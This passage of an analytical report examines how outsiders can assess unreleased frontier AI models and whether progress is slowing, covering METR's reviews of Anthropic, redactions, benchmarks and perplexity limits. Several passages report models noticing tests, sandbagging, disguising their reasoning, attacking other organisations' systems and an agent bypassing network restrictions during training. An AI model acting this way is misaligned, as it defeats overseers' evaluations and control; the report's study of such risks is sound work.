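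An early snapshot can also be weaker than the released model. Its successes still show roughly the minimum that the released model can do, unless later training removed the ability. Its failures are much weaker evidence of the released model's limits, because the model may have learned the skills since. Testers can measure the difference by repeating some of the tasks on the released model. Their results are hard to interpret unless they say which snapshot they used.

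### Comparing public and private documents

A reviewer can check a developer's reasoning without using the model by reading the company's unpublished evidence. In March, METR (2026) reviewed the unredacted version of Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 and found that the report generally presented its evidence clearly, with some exceptions.

A second review was much more critical. In May, METR (2026) concluded that Anthropic's February Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion on automated research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's earlier research had also found that people answer such questions unreliably. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before it could do all of it.

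That review came too late to help with the newest model, Mythos Preview. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that both the Risk Report and the review cover only Opus 4.6 and weaker models. Anthropic's staff had been using Mythos Preview for ten weeks when METR published its criticism.

The August Risk Report is the clearest example of what readers can learn from a private version. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares it with the public one. In the public version, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speedup from AI, "but not yet by a factor of 2", which its threshold for automated research requires. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate was just under two, and the company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low. But it added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR calculated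 an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private version.

The public wording accurately stated the central estimate but was misleading about how close that estimate was to the threshold and how unsure the company was about which side it was on. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low. It also found it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, almost four months after the date its findings apply to.

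### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

On the same day, METR published its assessment of how much AI is accelerating research at Anthropic. It was broader than the reviews because METR could request data as well as judge an argument Anthropic had written. The work lasted from 12 August to 29 October. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the effort at about two and a half full-time staff, or roughly half a year of one person's work.

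According to METR's summary, quoted by Mowshowitz, the material it saw included benchmark scores for internal models with sample tasks, training compute, gains in algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, surveys, counts of code written and documents on autonomous research. METR also held about 15 interviews. Anthropic excluded particularly sensitive topics from the interviews and, in a few cases, refused to share data it considered too sensitive. As Lorica notes, METR did not have unrestricted access to the unreleased models, so it was mainly analysing Anthropic's measurements rather than repeating them.

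METR's main calculation compares how fast AECI scores rose before and after October 2025. The answer depends on how it is done, and METR's overall judgement also draws on evidence that the public can't see:

| Estimate | Speed of progress compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's public August report | Below 2 |
| One indicator in the private version, calculated by METR | 1.97 |
| METR, from AECI scores | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
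| METR, with other ways of analysing the benchmarks | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| METR, with other developers' models included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2, but possibly nearer 1.3 or 3 |

According to Bot Mutiny, METR offers two explanations for the much lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less closely tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. METR also lists reasons why its estimate could be too high or too low. The AECI favours tasks with easily checked answers, and Anthropic's progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the later acceleration. But the index has sometimes risen more slowly than the models' effect on real work.

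METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration, and it guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. By that estimate, if the pace rose from 1 to 1.9, AI contributed 0.72 of the 0.9 increase, and the pace would have been about 1.7 without the other causes.

Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions match his own and that AI is speeding up research, though by how much is hard to measure. He also promised that Anthropic will publish its own analysis, including where the company stands relative to its policy. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces his statement.

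The remaining disagreement is about whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold. According to Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra of METR reads METR's report and Anthropic's policy as meaning that the company already has. Four days after the report, Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 without declaring the threshold crossed. More data of the same kind might not settle this, because the company would still have to choose whether to act when crossing is plausible or wait until it is probable.

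### What the redactions removed

METR got access on the condition that Anthropic could remove any non-public information from METR's report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the key evidence. METR could still disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether any findings depended on them. It could also share its main conclusions freely, but it acknowledges that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

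McCandlish accepts that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. He argues that details of what is driving the speedup are commercially sensitive, and that publishing them would show other developers how to go faster, which would make the risks worse. This is a reasonable argument against publishing the details, but it doesn't justify limiting access to one outside organisation. A second reviewer with the same access could test METR's interpretation without making anything public.

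There are some reasons to trust METR's reading. Mowshowitz says that its team had not expected substantial acceleration, so the hidden evidence must have been strong enough to change their minds. METR also has no direct financial stake in the answer. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that the organisation is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, although AI companies give it access and free use of their models.

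But much of the evidence had several plausible interpretations, and METR's staff disagreed about some of them. The two Anthropic researchers who worked most closely with METR also collected data for it, analysed some of that data and commented on the results. They probably know the subject better than anyone else, and METR needed their help to understand the data, but their views may have influenced how METR interpreted it.

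In September, Anthropic promised to embed third-party evaluators in the company, a more permanent arrangement, and OpenAI said it would do the same. McCandlish said METR's assessment was separate from that commitment and illustrated why such evaluators are a good idea. He named no embedded evaluators and reported no findings from any. Embedded evaluators could follow each new model from its first training run, whereas METR's published assessment of Anthropic covers nothing after October.

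### Questions the developer has never seen

A developer may report a high score because its model saw the test questions, or close copies of them, during training. This contamination is hard to rule out with public benchmarks. Anthropic's Mythos Preview card has a separate section on it, covering a software benchmark and two tests that use images. Outside testers can avoid most of the problem by keeping their questions secret. They need permission to run the model, but no access to its weights or training data.

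ARC Prize does not publish its semi-private puzzles, but to test a commercial model it has to send them to computers that the developer controls. The developer could record the puzzles and train on them later. The best protection is to replace the puzzles regularly, but that is expensive, and results from different sets are harder to compare.

Secret questions are good at exposing large exaggerations. Suppose a company claims that its model solves 80% of a type of problem, and a tester tries 50 new ones of the same difficulty. If the claim is true, the score should fall within about 11 percentage points of 80% in 95% of such tests. A score of 55% would be strong evidence against the claim, but a score of 75% would prove little. Even with 500 problems, the margin would be about 3.5 points, so ranking two strong models with similar scores requires a large set of questions, and good secret questions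 are scarce.

Secrecy also doesn't settle how to run the test, and GPT-6 Astra got two very different scores on ARC-AGI-3 depending on how it was run. ARC Prize published both scores on launch day, so OpenAI must have given it early access. OpenAI was about to sell the model and had good reason to want a high score published. A company that wants to keep its model secret doesn't have that reason to submit it.

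### Judging a model by its results

Outsiders can judge some of a model's outputs without using the model. Mathematicians, for example, can check a proof regardless of who or what wrote it. In October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model. Many came with proofs in Lean, a formal language that lets a small program check every step. OpenAI warned that the results without such proofs could contain errors.

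Anyone can run the Lean check on their own computer, which makes it one of the few tests that require no trust in the company. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the claim in the manuscript, since a program can verify a proof of the wrong theorem. They also have to judge whether the theorem was difficult or new.

The claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which Mills links to an unreleased research version of Claude, has weaker support. A mathematician at Anthropic has presented it, but that does not verify it. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a proof, requires publication, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians. Until experts or a formal checker confirm the argument, it is evidence only of what the mathematician believes the model achieved.

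A confirmed proof would show that the model, with whatever people and software helped it, could reach at least that level once, but not how often it succeeds. If a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of solving a problem on each independent attempt, it has a 63% chance of solving it at least once in 10,000 attempts, but a customer who tried once would almost certainly see it fail. A gap that large between what a company and a customer can try is plausible. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, loosely estimates that AI companies can use 10,000 times as much computing power on their models as the public can.

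For the same reason, an impressive result doesn't show that a model is stronger than public ones. Someone would have to give the public models the same problem, with similar computing power and help, before the solution appeared in their training data. A security firm made this kind of comparison with software bugs. According to Anthropic, as reported by Help Net Security, one in six of the confirmed bugs Mythos found had been missed by every other frontier model the firm tried. Outsiders can confirm a bug, and the comparison supports a ranking on that task. But Anthropic did not name the firm, so nobody else can check whether the other models had an equal chance.

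Outsiders can check claims about a released model more thoroughly. Anthropic says Fable 5.2 solved two open problems in theoretical physics, one of which required a calculation that researchers abandoned in 2003 as too laborious. Physicists can check the answers and also give Fable 5.2 the same problems again to see whether it needs luck or expert guidance. With the research version of Claude, they can only check the answers.

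Some evidence reaches the public without the developer's consent. Hugging Face disclosed the July attack on its systems four days before OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. Hugging Face's records could show only a minimum of what the models were capable of, because they covered what the attackers did and not what the models would have done with other instructions or more time.

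### What the law lets officials ask

California's SB 53 comes closest to covering models the public has never heard of. Large frontier developers must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they make of catastrophic risk from the internal use of their models, every three months by default. An official might learn that a company was using a powerful unreleased model. But the law doesn't require a list of models or test scores, so a company could comply without revealing that the model was stronger than anything on sale. The summaries are also exempt from the state's public records law.

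SB 53 also protects certain employees who report serious dangers to the authorities. This may be the more effective provision, because an employee knows which models exist and doesn't have to wait for an official to ask the right question.

In the EU, the AI Office can demand documents from the provider of a general-purpose model and evaluate the model. A provider must also notify the European Commission when a model passes 10²⁵ training operations or when it learns that one will. Officials can therefore learn of a large model before its release, though the amount of compute doesn't show how capable the model is. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model also leaves out models used only for research and development before they reach the market, so a company could argue that the definition doesn't cover an internal model it never intends to sell, such as Anthropic's Model 2.

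Illinois's audits do not start until 2028, too late for disputes about the models of 2026. The journalist Kelsey Piper has suggested a subpoena from the US Congress, which would be faster. Mowshowitz supports the idea and thinks Congress should read METR's full report along with Anthropic's other evidence. A subpoena would let Congress read the redacted passages without publishing them or needing Anthropic's permission.

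### Permission and models that notice tests

Reviewers who depend on a company for access have a reason to avoid offending it, even if nobody threatens them. METR's experience is mildly reassuring, because Anthropic gave it access that METR called unprecedented three months after METR's highly critical May review. But this is one company's conduct with one reviewer, and the Indian Express notes that the acceleration assessment covers only Anthropic. Developers that never invite reviewers in avoid this kind of criticism.

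A model may also behave differently because it recognises that it is being tested. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic considers the behaviour of Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in real use harder to predict because they suspected a test so often. The company supplements its tests with monitoring during training, reviews of internal transcripts and studies of the models' inner workings. Outside testers who can only send questions and read answers cannot use these methods.

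The danger for claims about the frontier is sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does worse than it can. A model that sandbagged would look weaker than its predecessor, so its developer could report in good faith that it did not advance the frontier. Anthropic looked for sandbagging on dangerous-capability tests in Mythos Preview and tried to measure whether the model suspected it was being tested without saying so. A model's own explanation of a poor score is little help if, as Mills's sources say, the most advanced models sometimes disguise their reasoning. Better evidence would come from work that gives the model no reason to suspect a test, such as months of ordinary use by staff, but those records belong to the company.

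## Is AI progress slowing, or does it only look that way from outside?

The public evidence up to November 2026 does not show a slowdown. The highest score on Epoch AI's index rose at least as fast in 2026 as in 2025, and METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did before October 2025. But the best public scores can stop rising for reasons largely unrelated to the technology, and observers have previously been unsure how to interpret such a pause.

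### Four causes of a flat line

Suppose the best public score on some set of tests has not risen for six months. The technology may be slowing, so that developers get less out of each round of research and computing. The tests may have saturated. Developers may be withholding their strongest models, or they may be holding back training on purpose. Each cause would leave other traces:

| Cause | Best unreleased models | Harder tests | Other signs |
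|---|---|---|---|
| The technology is slowing | Flat too | New models do no better than old ones | Developers spend more on training for smaller gains |
| The tests have saturated | Still improving | New models pull ahead of old ones | Scores bunch near the maximum |
| Developers withhold their strongest models | Still improving | New public models do no better than old ones | Results that no public model can match, then a sudden jump at release |
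| Developers hold back training | Flat or slower | New models do no better than old ones | The flattening starts at an announced pause or an agreed limit |

Scores from unreleased models would show in most cases whether progress is really slowing, but outsiders rarely see them. Harder tests are the best substitute, although they can only show whether the older tests were saturated. A slowdown, real or apparent, can also have several causes at once. Within a few months in 2026, developers withheld models, paused some training and ran out of hard tests.

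Anthropic's own tests of AI research skills show how saturated tests can hide progress. In the Mythos Preview card, Anthropic stopped reporting the tasks with a maximum score because they no longer separated recent generations of models. On tasks without a maximum, the models kept improving. In one, a model has to speed up the code that trains a language model. Claude Opus 4.5 achieved an average speedup of 17 times, Opus 4.6 of 34 times and Mythos Preview of 52 times.

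Another task, optimising a low-level program, even seemed to show a decline. Opus 4.5 reached a best speedup of 252 times, and its successor, Opus 4.6, reached only 190. But Opus 4.6 reached 427 with experimental software around it, so the drop is weak evidence that the model itself was less capable.

### How withheld models mislead a forecaster

In the following invented series, the strongest existing model improves by four points every quarter. Its developer releases nothing new for three quarters, then releases the model it finished in quarter 4.

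| Quarter | Public maximum | Overall maximum |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 150 | 150 |
| 2 | 150 | 154 |
| 3 | 150 | 158 |
| 4 | 150 | 162 |
| 5 | 162 | 166 |

A forecaster who fits a straight line to the public scores in quarter 4 gets a slope of zero and predicts 150 for quarter 8. At the real pace, the overall maximum will be 178 by then. In quarter 5, the public score jumps by 12 points, three times the real quarterly gain, and the same forecaster may announce a sudden acceleration. A line through all five public scores rises by only 2.4 points a quarter, still well below the real pace of 4. The public scores show a plateau followed by a jump, even though the pace of development never changed.

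Something similar happened with Anthropic's models in the spring. The score of its best general-access model on the company's index rose from 155.5 to 161.3 in the 12 days between the releases of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. The score of its best disclosed model had risen from 158.3 to 161.3 over two months.

### The apparent plateau of late 2024

Observers had to choose between these explanations at the end of 2024. Obsolete's *Is Deep Learning Actually Hitting a Wall?* reports that Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, told Reuters that gains from scaling up pretraining had plateaued. Pretraining is the first and largest phase of training, in which a model learns to predict text. The Information reported that OpenAI's new model, Orion, improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. Obsolete also points out that Sutskever's new company had far less money than its rivals, so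 he had an interest in saying that scale mattered less.

Another possible explanation was that developers were withholding strong models, which outsiders could not distinguish from failed ones. Anthropic had promised Claude 3.5 Opus by the end of the year and then removed the promise from its website. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* sets out two accounts. Bloomberg reported that the model's timetable had slipped and that the leading developers were disappointed with their large training runs. The research firm SemiAnalysis wrote that Anthropic had finished the model, that it performed well, and that the company was using it to improve the smaller Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A plausible commercial reason for doing this was that Anthropic charged $75 per million output tokens for its previous Opus model and $15 for Sonnet.

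OpenAI released Orion in February 2025 as GPT-4.5, to widespread disappointment, and then used less pretraining compute for GPT-5. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* presents the argument that this was a pause with two temporary causes: developers had run short of chips and found more efficient ways to turn computing power into performance. Josh You of Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI had about 500,000 AI chips at the start of 2025, and that a pretraining run of 10²⁷ operations, the size the earlier trend implied for GPT-5, would occupy at least 200,000 of them for months. Growing such runs a hundredfold every two years would require ten times as much capacity each year, which You considered unrealistic, while the same growth over three years would require about five times as much each year.

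Figures that OpenAI published in November 2026 suggest that progress in pretraining did slow for a time, as sceptics claimed, but that AI as a whole kept improving. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, observes that the company's pretraining results hardly differ between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Over the same period, the programming tasks that OpenAI's best model could complete about half the time grew in length from four minutes to roughly six hours. Nearly all of that progress came from later stages of training, especially from teaching models to reason before they answer. From GPT-5.3 onwards, pretraining improved steeply again.

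This reading has some weaknesses. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's curve is a measurement artefact. OpenAI also changed how it splits text into tokens after GPT-4, which may distort comparisons with the oldest models.

### Anthropic's slope-ratio test

Anthropic introduced a test for acceleration together with the AECI. It takes the models that set a new company record and plots their scores against their release dates. It then chooses one model as a breakpoint and fits one straight line to the period before it and another to the period after it. If b₁ is the earlier slope and b₂ the later one, both in points per year, then

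slope ratio = b₂ / b₁.

A ratio of 1 means that the pace has not changed, and a ratio of 2 means that it has doubled.

For Mythos Preview, Anthropic tried three breakpoints and got ratios from 1.86 to 4.3. These are the two extremes:

| Breakpoint | Earlier slope (points per year) | Later slope (points per year) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

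The earlier slopes are almost identical, so the disagreement is entirely about the recent period. With the later breakpoint, the second line depends on a single jump between two models released 61 days apart. Because the gap is so short, a one-point error in the jump changes the yearly slope by about six points. If Anthropic had announced the later model, unchanged, a month earlier, the measured slope would have been about twice as steep.

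Anthropic reran the analysis without certain groups of benchmarks and models. It also recalculated the index as of each past release, to check whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears. The upward bend remained, but its size varied considerably. The company said it did not know whether the faster pace would last.

Anthropic fitted a line through the scores of its frontier models up to Opus 4.6, with a slope of 13.6 points per year, and compared two newer models with it. Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above the line, or five months ahead of the trend. Opus 4.7, announced nine days later, was only 1.0 point above it, within the normal scatter, which seemed to suggest that the faster pace would not last. But Opus 4.7 belonged to a cheaper series of models, and Anthropic had tried to limit its cyber abilities, so its score was weak evidence about how fast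 the company's best models were improving.

Later estimates were lower than 4.3 but have risen since September. Anthropic's figure in the Opus 5.5 card was at least 1.5, according to Mowshowitz, and METR's estimate was 1.9 by November. Mythos Preview was thus part of a real change of pace, though the 4.3 estimate was far too high. The result surprised some specialists, including the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected AI to speed up progress by a factor of only 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026.

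### How much of the acceleration came from AI?

AI speeding up research is only one possible cause of a steeper trend line. In April, Anthropic gave four reasons for thinking that AI had not doubled the company's pace of research. The most direct was that it could trace the gains to specific advances by human researchers, who said in interviews that the models of the time had not helped them significantly. Anthropic conceded that this was the claim it could least support in public because the details were too sensitive.

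The company also argued that the slope is a backward-looking measure. Any help AI gave in building Mythos Preview came from older, weaker models, and nobody could yet observe what Mythos Preview would contribute to its successors. On closer inspection, the model's contributions were real but smaller than early reports of major discoveries had suggested, and in some cases it had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified.

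Anthropic's technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about four times as productive as they would be without AI. The company calculated that this would less than double the speed of progress, because new ideas also need computing power for large experiments. Doubling the speed would require a productivity gain roughly ten times larger.

These figures imply a more specific estimate if the speed of progress is proportional to researchers' productivity raised to a fixed power β. If a fortyfold gain in productivity doubles the speed, then β = ln 2 / ln 40, or about 0.19, and a fourfold gain raises the speed by a factor of 4^0.19, or about 1.3. The twelvefold gain that staff reported in October would raise it by a factor of about 1.6. METR's estimates imply a factor of about 1.7 from AI alone. The agreement may be partly luck, since the staff answers are unreliable and Anthropic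 did not publish its formula.

Evidence from code is also consistent with this. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026) concludes from standard economic models that coding agents alone have more than doubled researchers' effective output, provided that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Others at METR, where Kwa works, disagree. Even if he is right, doubling researchers' output would speed up progress by only 14% with β at 0.19.

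METR's November findings are compatible with Anthropic's explanation from April. METR attributes most of the acceleration in October 2026 to AI but thinks other causes probably played a large part in late 2025, when Anthropic was developing the models that led to Mythos Preview.

### The latest public trends

Epoch AI's index shows no flattening. Using data up to 1 September 2026, Epoch estimated that the record score had risen by about 14 points per year since September 2024. The record went from 161.3 points in April (GPT-5.5 Pro) to 167 in September (GPT-6 Astra) and 173.4 in November (Fable 5.2), a gain of 12.1 points in 200 days, or 22 points per year.

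Progress in public models seems to have sped up, but two scores are not enough to establish that. The published range for GPT-5.5 Pro extends about six points on either side of its score. If the range for Fable 5.2 is similar and the errors are independent, the real pace since April could be anywhere from about 7 to 38 points per year. Progress is very unlikely to have stopped, but it may still be slower than in 2025.

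METR times human experts on a set of mostly programming tasks, then estimates each model's time horizon, the length of task at which the model succeeds half the time. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) lists horizons of 40 minutes for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 3 hours for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. The horizon therefore doubled about every 3.7 months between o1 and GPT-5, and about every 3 months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6.

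But METR's estimate for Opus 4.6 ranges from 5 to 66 hours, because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks. If the true figure is 5 hours, the doubling time since GPT-5 would be about 8 months, a marked slowdown; if it is 66 hours, the doubling time would be about six weeks. Lee says the apparent acceleration could be real or a statistical artefact.

The problem has since worsened. In May, METR put Mythos Preview at "at least 16 hours" and warned that its current tasks can't measure reliably above that level. In June, it said its figures for GPT-5.6 Sol were not robust. If METR kept testing stronger models with the same tasks, its chart could show a plateau caused entirely by the limits of those tasks.

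Revenue offers evidence of progress that doesn't rely on benchmarks, because customers pay for models that do useful work. Todd calculates that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8-fold in early 2026. Much of this acceleration comes from Anthropic's rising share of the total. Its revenue grew about tenfold a year while OpenAI's grew three- to fourfold, so combined growth would speed up even if each company's growth rate stayed the same. These figures are hard to reconcile with a plateau in usefulness, but they don't prove that the technology is accelerating.

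Counts of discoveries avoid both problems. In August, METR published a study that used public records in cybersecurity, mathematics and algorithms to examine whether language models have raised the rate of discovery.

### The case for an approaching plateau

People who expect a plateau disagree about what will cause it, so different observations would prove them right.

Ord, whose argument concerns computing power, said in a 2026 discussion of his work on the Effective Altruism Forum that he expected "appreciable slowing in 2027+". The main worry is that recent progress depends on reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for successes. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* measures the information available to a model as it learns. In pretraining, each token of text can supply up to about 16 bits, enough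 to pick one token from a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000, or about 11 bits once the model knows how common each token is. A reward that indicates only whether an attempt succeeded supplies at most one bit for the whole attempt. For a 10,000-token attempt, that is about 100,000 times less information per token than in pretraining.

If this is the main constraint, each further gain will need many times more computing power, and progress will slow when companies can no longer afford it. But one bit of information about whether a program works may be far more useful than one bit about the next word, so the ratio doesn't measure how much a model learns.

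*METR Time Horizons* made a related forecast, and its best guess was a slowdown in 2026–7. It noted a reason to doubt this, which was that the rapid gains of 2024 and 2025 suggested capability depends less on computing power than people had believed. METR's finding that Anthropic's acceleration did not come from faster growth in training compute strengthens that doubt. According to Infobae, METR saw no sign of a major obstacle in algorithms, computing power or data over the next 12 months. METR isn't confident about this because its view of the obstacles changed several times during the investigation. Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis.

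Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, objects to the design of language models, which he called "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence in a September 2026 interview with the French magazine Alliancy. He has long argued that text contains too little about how the physical world works, and that errors accumulate when a system produces one token after another. If each step has an independent chance e of going irrecoverably wrong, the chance of completing n steps is (1 − e)^n, which shrinks quickly as n grows. The formula is correct, but its assumption is doubtful for current models, which can run a program, detect that it failed and try again.

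Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the field, emphasises reliability. In *The latest AI scaling graph* (2025), he praised the care that went into METR's tasks but rejected the premise of its chart, which ranks models by how long people take to do tasks that the models get right only half the time. Few employers would accept that success rate from a worker.

The results for Claude Opus 4.5 support him. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* reports a record horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success, but only 27 minutes at 80%, about the same as older models. If the risk of failure were constant for every minute of human working time, the 80% horizon would be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or 32%, of the 50% horizon, which is 93 minutes. Because the actual figure was only 27 minutes, Opus 4.5 must have failed many fairly short tasks for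 reasons other than their length.

In May 2026, the UK AI Security Institute estimated that the 80% horizon, the length of task that models can complete 80% of the time, was doubling about every four months. This weakens the claim that only unreliable performance is improving, although most jobs require far more than 80% reliability.

| View | Would support it | Would count against it |
|---|---|---|
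| Computing power will run short (Ord) | Larger training runs bring smaller gains, in unreleased models too | Steady gains without faster growth in compute |
| Language models are the wrong design (LeCun) | Models stay weak on unfamiliar and physical problems while their scores on text and code rise | Rapid gains on such problems without a new design |
| Models remain unreliable (Marcus) | Horizons at 80% or 99% success fall further behind those at 50% | Strict horizons grow as fast as lenient ones |
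| Progress will continue or speed up | New tests fall within months and unreleased models keep setting records | Several internal generations in a row score about the same |

On ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games that come without instructions, the best score with comparable software rose from 30% in July to 63% in September and 79% in November. These gains fit poorly with the idea that language models can't handle unfamiliar problems. LeCun could fairly reply that turn-based games on a screen are still far from the physical world.

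### Pauses in training

Developers held back some training in 2026 after their models broke into other organisations' systems during tests. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had imposed a two-week pause on reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, and it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. Anthropic wrote on 31 August that it had paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

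In September, after an agent bypassed network restrictions during a training run, OpenAI said it would pause all other tool-based training, evaluation and use of its most capable models. Reuters reported soon afterwards that the company had also shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October.

Pauses of this length hardly show in public data. At 14 points per year, two weeks of lost progress is about half a point on Epoch's index, far less than the uncertainty in any one score. Even a five-month gap would amount to only about six points. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, so a customer comparing products would have noticed a skipped version number rather than a plateau.

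Public calls for a slowdown are even weaker evidence. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked the industry to slow down in an essay of 12 September, and The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported him. But according to Mowshowitz, Anthropic wrote in the S-1 it filed for its stock-market listing that the call "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". METR's estimate of a doubled pace is for October, the month after the essay.

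### A limit based on perplexity

In November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a limit that would apply to all developers. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* recommends measuring models by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text it did not see in training. For N tokens, the log-perplexity is

L = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(tᵢ),

where p(tᵢ) is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. Perplexity itself is e^L. A model with a perplexity of 2 is on average as uncertain as someone choosing between two equally likely tokens.

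On OpenAI's main test set, which is its internal code, L was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. OpenAI's models have since gone below 0.8, and at about 0.76 one of them began to solve open problems in mathematics. Pachocki expects further surprising abilities between 0.70 and 0.68. He wants developers to agree on a first limit and not cross it until they can better understand and monitor AI behaviour, for example with a successor to today's methods for monitoring a model's written reasoning. He considers this urgent because he thinks AI could rapidly advance pretraining as early as 2027, faster than safety research could follow. So far, OpenAI attributes its steep gains in 2026 mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, and in small part to automation.

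Perplexity could help outsiders recognise a real slowdown, because it doesn't rely on a set of questions that models can eventually answer in full. But some text is unpredictable for any model, so L has a floor above zero, and nobody knows where it is. If the floor were 0.60, a fall from 0.80 to 0.76 would remove a fifth of the avoidable error, while an equal fall from 0.70 to 0.66 would remove two fifths. Pachocki himself warns that the curve flattens as models approach the floor, even if each small fall in L brings a larger gain in ability.

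Scores are also hard to compare across companies, which use different test texts and split text into tokens differently. Microsoft avoided both problems by testing its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's data with the same tokens. According to Mowshowitz, it scored 0.819, close to the base model of GPT-5.6 Sol. Other companies would need a common test set and a measure that doesn't depend on tokens, such as bits needed per byte of text. Researchers at Google DeepMind also object that a low score does not prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*.

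The most serious weakness of a perplexity limit is that perplexity doesn't capture gains from training after pretraining. OpenAI's models improved greatly between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 while their pretraining results barely moved, so a limit on perplexity alone would have permitted almost all of that progress. Pachocki acknowledges this and proposes combining perplexity with other measurements, which he does not specify.

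His proposal also sets no initial limit or date. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026), citing Reuters, says the proposal does not specify what safety milestone developers would have to reach, how they would measure it or who would verify it. If companies adopted such a limit, it would be easy to distinguish from a natural plateau, because several developers' models would stop just short of the same published number at about the same time, whereas a technical obstacle would probably stop them at different levels.
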